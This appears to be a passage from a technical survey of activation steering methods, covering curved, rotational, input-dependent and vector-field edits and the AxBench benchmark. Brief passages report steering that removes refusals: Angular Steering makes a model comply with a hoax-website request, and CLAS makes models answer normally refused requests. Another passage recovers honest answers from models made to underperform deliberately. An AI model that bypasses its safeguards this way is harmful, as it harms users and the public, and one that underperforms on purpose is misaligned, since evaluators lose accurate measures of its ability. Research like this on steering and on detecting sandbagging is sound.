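*DiMaS* (2026) applies optimal transport to models that control robots. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a toy experiment in which more flexible edits performed better than simple ones but needed more data.

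### Moving along curved components

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses kernel PCA and keeps only 20 components. Kernel PCA here amounts to adding products of the activation's entries as extra features and running ordinary PCA on the longer vectors. The components can be curved because a straight line in the larger space can correspond to a curve in the original one.

At a width of 2,048, all the products of up to two entries would give about 2.1 million features. Kernel PCA never computes them, because it needs only the similarity between each pair of examples in the larger space. The polynomial kernel gives this directly:

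k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)ᵖ

Here γ is a constant and p is 2 or 3. With p = 1, the method reduces to ordinary PCA. Raval and colleagues used at most 2,000 activations for each fit, so the largest matrix they factorised was 2,000 × 2,000.

Let C(h) be the 20 coordinates of an activation, and let u be the difference between the two classes' mean coordinates, scaled to length one. Steering adds αu to C(h), but the model needs a full activation, and most points in the larger space don't correspond to one exactly. An approximate inverse, G, therefore reconstructs an activation by combining the training activations. Twenty components can't capture everything in h, so the method also adds back whatever the reconstruction of the unsteered activation missed. The complete edit is

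h → h + G(C(h) + αu) − G(C(h))

C and G are nonlinear, so the size and direction of the shift depend on h. If they were linear, the last two terms would differ by a constant vector, and the edit would be activation addition.

Raval and colleagues compared Curveball with a difference in means on two small instruction-tuned models. The first four rows of the table show the largest increase in the probability of the answer that matches the behaviour, in percentage points. The last four show the increase in a language model's score for written answers, out of 100.

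| Behaviour | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
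| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball won seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons, but on written answers it won only three, lost four and tied one. The multiple-choice results for Phi need some caution because the straight direction barely worked there, although it changed Phi's written answers a great deal. Raval and colleagues varied α for both methods, but one unit of α means different things in the two spaces, so the ranges they tried may not have been equally suitable. The scores also don't measure damage to other abilities.

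Curveball also takes more computation than plain addition. For each token generated, it compares the activation with all the stored examples and then reconstructs the activation from them. This takes millions of multiplications, whereas adding a vector takes a few thousand additions.

### An exact solution that overfits

If a model deliberately answers badly in a test, we have no activations from honest answers and can't compute a difference in means. *Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) presents ActFlow, which builds a steering vector from a few questions with known answers. It looks for a single vector that, when added to the activation at the end of each question, gives the correct answer the highest score.

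With 40 questions and four options each, there are 160 scores to control. The Jacobian, J, is the matrix that describes how each score responds to a small change in x. If Δ is the desired change in the scores, the task is to solve Jx = Δ. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 entries in x, so there are infinitely many solutions. SVD gives the shortest:

x = Σ (uₐ·Δ / σₐ) vₐ

Here vₐ is a direction in activation space, uₐ is the pattern of score changes it produces, and σₐ is the singular value that links them. Dividing by σₐ makes the steps longer along weak directions, which have small singular values. If the singular values are 10 and 0.1, one unit of change along each pattern takes a step of 0.1 in the first direction and 10 in the second. Tan and colleagues suspected that the long steps along weak directions fit quirks of the particular questions, so they also tried keeping only the five strongest directions.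 Both versions move towards the target in 40 steps and recompute J at each one.

They evaluated this on science questions with three models of seven to eight billion parameters, each of which either a prompt or a LoRA update had made answer wrongly. With 40 labelled questions, the average accuracies were:

| Version | Labelled questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| All directions | 92% | 61% |
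| Five directions | 84% | 85% |

The exact solution overfits. Keeping only five directions gave higher accuracy on new questions in 16 of 18 combinations of model and number of labelled questions. Plain gradient descent towards the same target did better than this with four labelled questions but worse with 40. Gradient descent moves slowly along weak directions, so stopping it early has a similar effect to leaving them out.

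The resulting vectors were nearly orthogonal to the difference in means that Tan and colleagues computed from honest answers. The median absolute cosine was 0.05, compared with 0.01 for a random direction. A few labelled answers constrain only a small part of x, so very different vectors can fit them.

Five directions will not suit every case. Tan and colleagues also tried a rule that chooses the number of directions from the singular values. This rule usually did about as well as using five, but it kept too few directions on the Qwen model with the LoRA update. Accuracy there with 40 labelled questions averaged 37%, compared with at least 93% when using five directions.

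## Rotations and input-dependent steering

Activation addition changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Adding (5, 0) to (3, 4) gives (8, 4), which points more towards the first axis but is also longer, at 8.9 instead of 5. Rotational methods change the direction but keep the length, so turning (3, 4) to the same angle gives (4.47, 2.24). Other methods still use addition but, like LoReFT, let its strength or direction depend on the activation.

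### Reflecting, then turning

Pham and Nguyen (2024) observe in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* that activations in the same layer have roughly the same length. They argue that a large steering vector disrupts this, while a small one may be too weak to change the model's behaviour.

Their method first trains a linear probe w for each layer, so that w·h is positive for activations from good answers and negative for those from bad ones. Activations with a positive score stay as they are. The method reflects the others across the boundary between the two classes:

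h′ = h − 2(w·h)w/‖w‖²

The reflection h′ has the same length as h and the opposite score. A small network predicts an angle from h, and the method turns h by that angle towards h′, going past it if the angle is large enough. For example, if w = (1, 0) and h = (−3, 4), the reflection is (3, 4), which is 73.7 degrees from h. A predicted angle of 90 degrees would turn h past the reflection, to (4, 3).

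The angle network learns from pairs of good and bad answers to the same question. Its target is zero for an activation from a good answer. For an activation from a bad answer, the target is the angle between it and the activation at the same position in the good answer. This angle is somewhat arbitrary, because the fifth token of one answer need not correspond to the fifth token of the other.

Pham and Nguyen edited five layers. They trained the method on most of one half of TruthfulQA and tested it on the other half. The table gives MC1 scores, with standard errors of about 2.5 points.

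| Method | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 29.6 | 36.4 | 54.3 |
| LoRA | 29.1 | 38.6 | 54.8 |
| ITI | 33.7 | 39.9 | – |
| Addition predicted by a network | 33.7 | 29.3 | 50.6 |
| Pseudo-rotation | 51.8 | 52.3 | 55.0 |
| Pseudo-rotation without the angle network | 30.1 | 35.9 | 53.8 |

The predicted addition is the most useful baseline because, like rotation, it depends on the activation, and it uses the same training data. Rotation beat it by 18 to 23 points on the Llama models, but this may not be because rotation preserves length. The addition network has to learn to predict thousands of numbers from fewer than 400 questions, while the rotation network predicts one number. The reflection alone also preserves length, and it barely helped.

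The method also raised accuracy on tests of social bias, ethics and toxicity. The largest gain was on ethics questions with Llama 2, from 21.7% to 60.9%, although those percentages match 5 and 14 correct answers out of only 23.

### Rotation in a fixed plane

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate every activation in the same two-dimensional plane. To find the first axis, b₁, they compute a difference in means at two points in every layer and keep the one that is most similar to the others on average. The second axis, b₂, is the main direction in which these candidates vary, adjusted to be at right angles to b₁. If ρ is the length of the part of h that lies in the plane, and h₀ is the rest of h, the edit is

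h → h₀ + ρ(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

The method needs no gradient training, and the user controls it by setting the angle θ. Vu and Nguyen steered Qwen2.5 7B at four angles and asked it each time to create a hoax website. The model refused at 20 degrees, offered a fictional illustration at 100, complied at 200, and proposed a site about spotting misinformation at 300. They also describe an adaptive version that rotates only activations already aligned with the feature.

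Vu and Nguyen present addition as a special case of rotation. This is true if length doesn't matter and the plane contains h, but their plane is fixed and usually won't contain h. If the part of h inside the plane is only a tenth as long as h, no θ can raise the cosine between the activation and b₁ above 0.1. That may explain why *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* found that Angular Steering preserved Gemma 2 9B's other abilities but changed the target behaviour less than 10% of the time.

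Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, argue that Angular Steering's formula fails to preserve length and that this makes small models produce broken text. But the formula as they print it does preserve length, since the part in the plane has length ρ before and after the edit and the rest doesn't change. They point to the case θ = 0, where the edit can still change an activation, but only its direction.

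Angular Steering turns the in-plane part of every activation to the same angle θ, while Selective Steering turns each one by θ from its current direction. Suppose two activations have in-plane parts (3, 4) and (−3, 4), and θ is 90 degrees. Angular Steering moves both to (0, 5), which erases the difference between them in the plane. Selective Steering moves them to (−4, 3) and (−4, −3), so they stay as far apart as before. This preserves more information, but it brings back a weakness of activation addition, because it also turns activations that already point the right way.

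Selective Steering also edits fewer layers. At each layer, it projects the mean activations of the two classes onto b₁ and edits the layer only if the projections have opposite signs. In Qwen2.5 7B, the projections of the two classes overlap near zero in the early layers and separate in the middle ones.

Dang and Ngo tested angles around the full circle on eight models. Perplexity never exceeded their threshold with Selective Steering, but often did with both versions of Angular Steering, especially on the smallest models. Selective Steering also changed refusals more reliably on some of the models that had been hardest to steer. Since both formulas preserve length, the improvement must come from something else, such as the choice of layers or the different kind of rotation. I suspect the choice of layers matters more, but the comparison changes both at once.

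### Separating angle from length

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, compare several rules using the same difference-in-means direction s, scaled to length one. One of them is Spherical Steering, which turns each activation within the plane that contains both h and s:

h → r(γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

Here r is the length of h, v is the direction of the component of h perpendicular to s, and γ is the target cosine between the edited activation and s. Setting s = (1, 0) and γ = 0.894 gives the rotation of (3, 4) in the opening example.

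Its natural counterpart is matched addition, which adds s with a different strength for each token so that every activation reaches the same γ. For (3, 4) it would add 5 and give (8, 4). The two rules produce the same direction and differ only in length. The six rules in the study were:

| Rule | Keeps the length | Same final angle for every token |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | No | No |
| Fixed addition, then restoring the length | Yes | No |
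| Matched addition | No | Yes |
| Turning by a fixed angle towards s | Yes | No |
| Spherical Steering | Yes | Yes |
| Spherical Steering, then multiplying the length by β | No, unless β = 1 | Yes |

Aparin and Gaintseva tested seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on truthfulness, toxicity and two sentiment datasets, editing one layer three-quarters of the way through each model. Linear probes detected these concepts about as well after all activations were scaled to the same length, but did little better than chance when given only the length. This supports the main assumption behind rotation, that an activation's direction encodes the concept.

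Even so, keeping the activation's length fixed often hurt the model. At high values of γ, Spherical Steering raised perplexity and lowered MMLU accuracy much more than matched addition did. At γ = 0.7, making the rotated activation 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the target tasks changed by at most about 2.5 points. The best length could be greater, since 20% was the largest increase tested.

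This may be because rotation shrinks the rest of the activation to make room for s. By the formula, if h starts at right angles to s and γ is 0.7, Spherical Steering shrinks the rest to 71% of its original size, while matched addition leaves it unchanged and makes the whole activation 40% longer. In the opening example, the second coordinate falls from 4 to 2.24 with rotation but stays at 4 with addition. Aparin and Gaintseva similarly suspect that strong rotation leaves too little room for other information.

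The Llama and Qwen models also normalise an activation before attention and before the MLP, so the next component receives the same input whatever the activation's length. Length can still matter in the residual stream, because the outputs of later layers have more influence when added to a shorter vector.

The results for fixed addition don't fit this explanation well, because it performed about the same whether or not the method restored the activation's original length afterwards. The evidence against preserving length is therefore strongest for large edits that force every token to the same angle. Editing many layers could also change the result, because repeated additions can keep increasing an activation's length.

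### Choosing the least disruptive rotation

There are many activations with the right length and the right cosine with the steering direction. Spherical Steering chooses the closest one to h, but COAST, the method from *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, chooses the one that should disturb other features least. After scaling h and the steering direction d to length one, it looks for the activation x that solves

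minimise (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and d·x = α

where α is the target cosine. COAST then restores the original length.

The objective measures how much the edit changes the other features. If f is a feature direction, the change along it is f·(x − h). Squaring this and averaging over all the other features gives the objective, with Σ equal to the average of ffᵀ. Nobody has a full list of a model's features, so COAST instead uses the average of hhᵀ over activations from ordinary text. The objective then penalizes changes more along directions where activations are usually large.

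For example, let d = (1, 0, 0), h = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and α = 0.6. Spherical Steering gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), shrinking the second and third entries by 20% each. Suppose Σ is diagonal and penalizes changes to the second entry nine times as heavily as changes to the third. The best choice is then about (0.6, 0.57, 0.56), which changes the second entry less and the third more. If we leave out the first entry, which changes equally in both cases, the penalty falls from 0.155 to 0.065.

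If Σ is the same in all directions, the solution is the same as Spherical Steering's. Otherwise, COAST starts from that solution and improves it in small steps that keep the length and cosine fixed. Steering this way slowed generation by 0.9% to 4.0% compared with no steering.

The extra optimisation made very little difference. Across four models, COAST and plain spherical rotation differed by at most about 0.3 points in average accuracy on six short benchmarks, and by about two points in how often they changed the target behaviour. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so differences this small don't show that either method is better.

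The paper also reports a correlation stronger than −0.9 between its measure of damage and the model's accuracy. But stronger steering increases measured damage and lowers accuracy, which would produce a correlation even if the measure couldn't predict which of two equally strong edits was safer.

### Steering several traits at once

In a sum of several steering vectors, long vectors dominate short ones and opposing vectors partly cancel. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a single rotation.

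ORBIT starts with a plane for each trait, as in Angular Steering, and uses SVD to combine the planes into one subspace. At each token, it then computes the activation's coordinate along each trait direction bₖ. A trait with a positive coordinate needs no correction. A trait with a negative coordinate gets a weight gₖ equal to the size of that coordinate, and the target direction t is Σ gₖbₖ scaled to length one. The edit is

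h → h₀ + ‖h₁‖t

where h₁ is the part of h inside the shared subspace and h₀ is the rest. If no trait needs correction, the activation stays as it is. ORBIT needs no gradient training, so a developer can change the set of traits without retraining.

The rule is rather abrupt. With a single trait, an activation whose in-plane part is (−0.1, 5) moves to (5, 0), while one at (0.1, 5) doesn't move. The weights affect how ORBIT balances several traits, but they don't reduce the turn for an activation that is only slightly on the wrong side.

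Rotation also has little effect when h₁ is short. Ghasemi and colleagues therefore add a small shift towards each trait that needs it and tune its size for each combination of traits. Their best results come from using rotation and addition together, and rotation alone steers much less in these cases.

They tested one to three traits at a time, drawn from five that included humour, empathy and deception. GPT-4o-mini rated each trait from 0 to 10. These are the average scores on Llama 3.2 3B:

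| Number of traits | No steering | Sum of CAA vectors | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 2.69 | 3.99 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 2.50 | 4.03 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 2.33 | 3.75 |

ORBIT's answers were also slightly more coherent than CAA's. Its advantage was smaller for conversational tones such as casual or concise, and with three tones CAA scored slightly higher on both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The average can rise even if one trait gets worse, so Ghasemi and colleagues also used a measure that is positive only if every trait improves. ORBIT was the only method with a positive result in every setting, though the smallest was 0.02.

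### Learning the strength from the activation

Contextual linear activation steering (CLAS) keeps the steering direction fixed but learns how strongly to apply it. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, use the edit

h → h + (c·h + b)d

The direction d is a unit vector from a probe trained on labelled prompts. Gradient descent trains c and b in every layer to make example answers more likely, while d and the model's weights stay frozen. If c is zero, the edit is ordinary activation addition with a separate strength for each layer.

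CLAS has the same form as a rank-one DiReFT edit, except that DiReFT also trains the output direction. Hsu and colleagues used DiReFT as their ReFT baseline, so their comparison tests whether taking that direction from a probe works better than training it.

The tests covered 11 behaviours, including reasoning step by step, translating into another language and writing C++. The test prompts did not ask for the behaviour. Each method was trained on ten example answers per behaviour. Unlike LoRA and ReFT, CLAS and fixed-strength steering also used 50 to 200 labelled prompts to find the direction. LoRA, ReFT and CLAS all used rank one and acted on every token. The table gives average accuracy on ten of the behaviours.

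| Model | Fixed strength | CLAS | ReFT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.5 | 58.3 | 65.1 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0 | 86.3 | 76.8 | 78.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.6 | 83.5 | 73.7 | 82.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.1 | 88.4 | 84.9 | 77.9 |

CLAS scored highest on the three larger models, beating the next best method by 0.6 to 7.5 points. Raising the rank of LoRA or ReFT to four or eight did not help consistently.

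The eleventh behaviour was answering requests that the model would normally refuse. After training, models with LoRA or ReFT almost never answered them, while models with CLAS usually did. Including this behaviour raises CLAS's average lead over LoRA across the four models from about four points to more than ten.

With more training data, the three methods score much closer together. CLAS falls behind LoRA at 100 examples and leads again at 450, but by less than three points. The next table includes all 11 behaviours and averages the results across the four models.

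| Example answers | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.3 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| 100 | 82.7 | 85.0 | 82.3 |
| 450 | 83.9 | 81.2 | 82.4 |

LoRA's average was lower with 450 examples than with 100, which suggests that differences of a few points partly reflect how well each training run went. CLAS is most useful when example answers are scarce and labelled prompts are easy to get.

### Damage to other tasks

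Hsu and colleagues also steered each model towards one behaviour and tested it on all 11, this time with prompts that stated the task. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the unsteered model, again averaged over four models.

| Steering towards | CLAS | Fixed strength | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step maths | −3.1 | −8.0 | −3.0 | −6.9 |
| Refusing toxic messages | −13.4 | −5.4 | −19.6 | −27.3 |
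| Answering normally refused requests | −8.7 | −2.4 | −58.9 | −53.0 |

CLAS did less damage than ReFT in every row, but fixed-strength steering did the least damage in the last two rows. Some individual results were also much worse than the averages. When Hsu and colleagues used CLAS to make Llama 3.1 70B refuse toxic messages, its MMLU accuracy fell by 88 points, compared with 6 for fixed strength. A strength that depends on the activation can still be large on inputs that need no steering, because ten training examples give little information about when the model should behave normally.

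Training probably broke the LoRA and ReFT models in the last row, since both lost more than 50 points and still failed at the behaviour. That row therefore isn't a fair measure of either method in general.

### Which part of the flexibility helps

Hsu and colleagues compared several ways to set the strength, using the same ten example answers and, in most cases, the same directions. These are the averages over all 11 behaviours and four models:

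| Strength | How they set it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed number | Trying values and scoring the answers | 66.2 |
| One fixed number | Gradient descent | 43.8 |
| One fixed number per layer | Gradient descent | 48.8 |
| One number times a gate | Training a probe, then trying values | 67.2 |
| Depends on the activation (CLAS) | Gradient descent | 79.3 |
| The same, with a random direction | Gradient descent | 61.9 |

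With the same loss and data, letting the strength depend on the activation raised accuracy from 48.8 to 79.3. That gap probably overstates the benefit of input-dependence. Gradient descent changes a fixed strength by only about one learning rate per update, whereas the input-dependent strength c·h adds up small changes across thousands of entries, so it can grow much faster. The same problem of scale made early supervised steering vectors look weak. The 13-point gain over the best fixed strength found by search is a fairer estimate, though the search allowed only one strength for the whole model.

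The gate comes from DSAS, which multiplies a fixed strength by a probe's estimate of whether the input needs steering. An earlier method, CAST, uses a gate that is either on or off. The DSAS gate raised accuracy by only one point here, so deciding when to steer was not enough. CLAS also learns a different scale for each layer and can reverse the steering direction.

Surprisingly, letting the strength vary more than doubled the score of a random direction, which was only 28.8 with a fixed strength. On six of the 11 behaviours, including maths and translation, random directions did about as well as the probe's, but they did much worse at changing vocabulary or writing summaries. So part of CLAS's improvement comes from learning a flexible edit that makes the example answers likely, regardless of what the direction represents.

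Flexibility also helped much more with some behaviours than others:

| Behaviour | CLAS | Fixed strength |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 93.8 | 58.5 |
| Step-by-step maths | 76.0 | 42.0 |
| Translation | 65.0 | 43.3 |
| Positive sentiment | 87.5 | 86.0 |
| Elaborate vocabulary | 77.0 | 81.8 |

Steering at a fixed strength can make a whole answer more positive, but it can't make one part positive and another negative. Hsu and colleagues tested this by asking for three copies of a document in a structured file. CLAS made the first copy negative and the second positive, and left the third almost unchanged. No fixed strength could do this with the same direction, and high strengths often broke the file format.

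CLAS is also quicker to tune. On Qwen2.5 7B, training took an average of 168 seconds per behaviour. Searching for one fixed strength took about an hour because the model had to generate full answers at each strength tested.

### Following a field of directions

CLAS changes the strength but always pushes along the same line. ODESteer (2026) lets the direction change too, by treating steering as movement through activation space. At every point, a vector field u gives the direction to move in, and the method can follow it in small steps:

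hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + ηu(hₖ)

where η is the step size. A natural choice for u is the direction in which activations become more typical of desired examples relative to undesired ones. Mathematically, this is the gradient of log p₊(h) − log p₋(h), where p₊ and p₋ are the densities of the two groups.

Suppose activations are one-dimensional and both groups are Gaussian, with a mean of −2 for the undesired group and 3 for the desired group. If both groups have a standard deviation of 1, the field is 5 everywhere, so every step is ordinary activation addition. If the undesired group's standard deviation is 2 instead, the field becomes 3.5 − 0.75h. It pushes an activation at −6 with strength 8 and one at 2 with strength 2. The field reaches zero at about 4.7, which is past the desired group's mean, so following it for too long still causes overshoot.

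Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, estimate such a field from stored examples. Their method, COBRAS, moves an activation towards nearby desired examples and away from nearby undesired ones. It takes several steps, recomputing the direction each time and keeping the activation's length fixed. An optimal transport algorithm calculates each example's weight, so there is no network to train.

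Two factors control how far the activation moves. The first is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(2κ cos(h, m)))

where m is the difference between the group means and κ is a constant. It approaches zero as the activation becomes more aligned with m. The second is a gate based on the prompt, which reduces steering when the prompt is unlike the examples used to build the field.

Dalili and colleagues compared the methods on written answers to TruthfulQA, using the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness:

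| Model | No steering | CAA | Spherical Steering | ODESteer | COBRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 32.1 | 40.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.9 | 63.2 | 60.8 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 | 61.0 | 63.5 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8 | 67.7 | 61.4 | 69.2 | 69.7 |

ODESteer and CAA have almost the same average truthfulness score, so a changing direction did not reliably help. ODESteer made Llama 3.1 8B more helpful than CAA did, winning 56.3% of comparisons with the unsteered model against CAA's 50.9%. COBRAS had the highest truthfulness score on every model, but its lead over the next best method ranged from 0.3 to 4.6 points.

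Several methods fitted on TruthfulQA lowered accuracy on maths and general knowledge. Dalili and colleagues then added a simple gate to CAA, Spherical Steering, ODESteer and COBRAS on Llama 3.1 8B. The gate uses a prompt's closeness to the undesired examples to turn steering down on prompts unlike TruthfulQA questions. Accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU returned almost to normal for all four methods, but TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.8 to 4.5 points. The gate is a practical safeguard, but it won't help if the model needs to be more truthful and solve a maths problem in the same answer.

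COBRAS slowed generation by 32% because it compares each activation with many stored examples. Using a quarter of the examples and two steps reduced the slowdown to 7% but lowered the truthfulness score by 1.8 points.

### Learned curves

A vector field gives the direction in which to move an activation next but doesn't identify intermediate degrees of a concept. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) learn a curve through those intermediate states in text-to-image models. For ageing, they generate images of a person at five stages of life, from preteen to elderly, using the same initial noise. The activations for the middle stages usually lie off the straight line between the youngest and oldest.

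Their method, KANSteer, trains two functions together. An encoder e turns an activation into a single number, its position along the concept, and a decoder c turns each position into a point on a curve. The edit is

h → h + c(e(h) + α) − c(e(h))

so α is the distance to move along the curve. Training fits the differences between activations at different stages and penalises positions that come out in the wrong order. The method has the same structure as steering with kernel PCA, but it learns the curve from ordered examples.

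Suppose the curve is c(z) = (z, z²). Moving from z = 0 to z = 1 adds (1, 1), while moving from z = 1 to z = 2 adds (1, 3). Along a straight line, both steps would add the same vector.

Butt and colleagues compared curved and straight steering on the image model FLUX.1-schnell, using the same training examples for both. Curved steering lowered FID, a measure of how far the generated images differ from a reference set, from 47.9 to 28.6. A score for how well the change in the image matched the change in the text rose from 0.108 to 0.170. Straight steering tended to leave the image almost unchanged and then jump to the final stage, while curved steering moved through the stages more gradually.

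This is good evidence that a curve helps when the intermediate stages matter and examples of them are available. Most steering datasets for language models contain only examples with and without a behaviour, so a developer couldn't use them to train KANSteer in this way. The developer would first need answers that showed, for example, five increasing degrees of caution and were otherwise as similar as possible.

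## Steering methods on shared benchmarks

With Llama 2 7B, LoFiT scored 58.1 on MC1, TruthfulQA's main multiple-choice measure, and SEA scored 39.4. The 19-point difference is not a fair comparison of the methods, because Yin and colleagues trained LoFiT on TruthfulQA questions and edited the base model, while Qiu and colleagues computed SEA's projections from a different dataset, HaluEval, and edited the chat model.

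Even the score without steering differs between papers. For Llama 2 7B Chat, it was 37.0 in the SEA experiments, 29.6 in the pseudo-rotation experiments and 28.5 in the REAL experiments. The 8.5-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is more than three times SEA's gain, and may come from differences in prompt format and choice of test questions. Scores for written answers also depend on the judge. SEA's gain on Llama 2 7B was far larger in tests by Wang and colleagues than in the original tests.

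To rank the methods, someone has to run them all on the same models, with the same examples and the same judge.

### How AxBench works

Wu, Arora and colleagues built AxBench to compare steering methods on free-form text. They tested layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts for each layer. The concepts came from a public list of machine-written descriptions, such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations".

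For each concept, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 72 answers that included the concept, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers to other instructions. The 144 examples for each concept cost less than a cent in total. Fine-tuning used only the 72 answers with the concept. Prompting used none of the examples. Instead, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept even where it didn't fit, and this instruction came before the user's request in the Gemma model's input.

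The test used ten everyday instructions per concept. The steered model answered each one at 14 strengths, in up to 128 tokens. Five of the instructions were used to choose the best strength for that concept, except with prompting and fine-tuning, which have no strength setting. The other five gave the score.

GPT-4o-mini then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (C), how well it related to the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

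3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or 0 if any of the three is 0. Suppose the concept is baseball and the instruction asks how to reduce air pollution:

| Answer | C | I | F | Harmonic mean | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice, no baseball | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Fluent text about baseball only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Good advice with one forced comparison to baseball | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
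| Good advice built around baseball | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An unsteered model nearly always scores 0, because nothing leads it to mention the concept. A low average usually means most answers failed completely on at least one part. For instance, a method would average 0.25 if one answer in six scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, but that agreement is only moderate. Yang and colleagues, who use the same judge, had five people each rate 30 steered answers. The correlation was 0.57 between people and 0.58 between people and GPT-4o-mini. Averaging over 2,500 answers removes most random errors, but it would not remove a consistent preference by the judge for one kind of text.

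### Good detectors that steer badly

AxBench also covers sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which supply steering vectors without labelled examples. An SAE is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and the decoder adds the directions together. A language model then labels each feature from texts in which it is active. AxBench took its concepts from these labels, so each concept already had a matching feature. Steering with an SAE means adding that feature's direction to the activation.

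The table averages results over the four layers. The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method beat the SAE feature, with ties counted as half. Detection is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher detection score than a text without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Win rate | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% | 0.929 |
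| LoReFT | 0.741 | 89.0% | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B only, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | 88.8% | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 82.5% | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 81.8% | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 58.7% | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 50.0% | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.157 | 48.8% | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 43.0% | 0.940 |
| Supervised vector | 0.026 | 34.3% | 0.912 |

Prompting's lead over LoReFT comes entirely from the 9B model. Both methods averaged 0.71 on the 2B model, but on the 9B model prompting averaged 1.07 and LoReFT 0.77.

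Difference in means had the best detection score, though its lead over the probe and ReFT-r1 was not statistically significant. It steered poorly, and the probe steered even worse. Evidently, a direction that separates texts with a concept from texts without it does not always make the model write about that concept, as results with ITI's probe directions had already suggested. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept also did not improve steering.

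However, the detection test is fairly easy. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so the texts with the concept must contain many telltale words.

Wu, Arora and colleagues had limited computing power, so they chose the training settings for the supervised vector, the probe and ReFT-r1 by detection score. A vector tuned for detection may be far too weak for steering. This is another reason to distrust the supervised vector's score of 0.026, besides the small size of the edit during training.

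Scores also depend on the layer. On the 9B model, difference in means fell from 0.322 at layer 20 to 0.158 at layer 31, and ReFT-r1 fell from 0.630 to 0.401. Small gaps between layers are weaker evidence of a layer effect, because each layer has its own list of concepts. Even prompting, which edits no layer, scored 0.698 on the 2B model with one list and 0.731 with the other.

### Better features and better labels

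An SAE label describes the text in which a feature is active, which may differ from the text the model produces when that feature is amplified. Two later papers argue that AxBench therefore steered with many unsuitable features.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure what a feature does to the output. They pass the feature's direction through the matrix that the model uses to score words, and keep the 20 tokens with the highest scores. Next, they run the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," with the feature strongly amplified, and find which of those 20 tokens the model now ranks highest. If this token has rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, and probability p, its value is

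(1 − r/V) p

The output score is this value minus the corresponding value without amplification.

One feature at layer 22 had an output score of 0.81, and its top tokens were all forms of "hair". Amplifying it produced a sentence about a girl with messy hair. A feature at layer 8 was active on the word "primary" but had an output score close to zero. Amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Features with high output scores were mostly in the last third of the network, while features in the first half mostly tracked the input.

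Arad and colleagues first tested the output score by counting how often a feature's top 20 tokens appeared in short steered texts. Keeping only features with scores of at least 0.9 raised the average from about 0.5 or 0.6 tokens per text to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The test is partly circular, because the output score itself measures whether amplifying a feature promotes the same 20 tokens.

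The AxBench results on Gemma 2 9B are more independent:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Much of the two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report was present before they filtered anything. Filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31.

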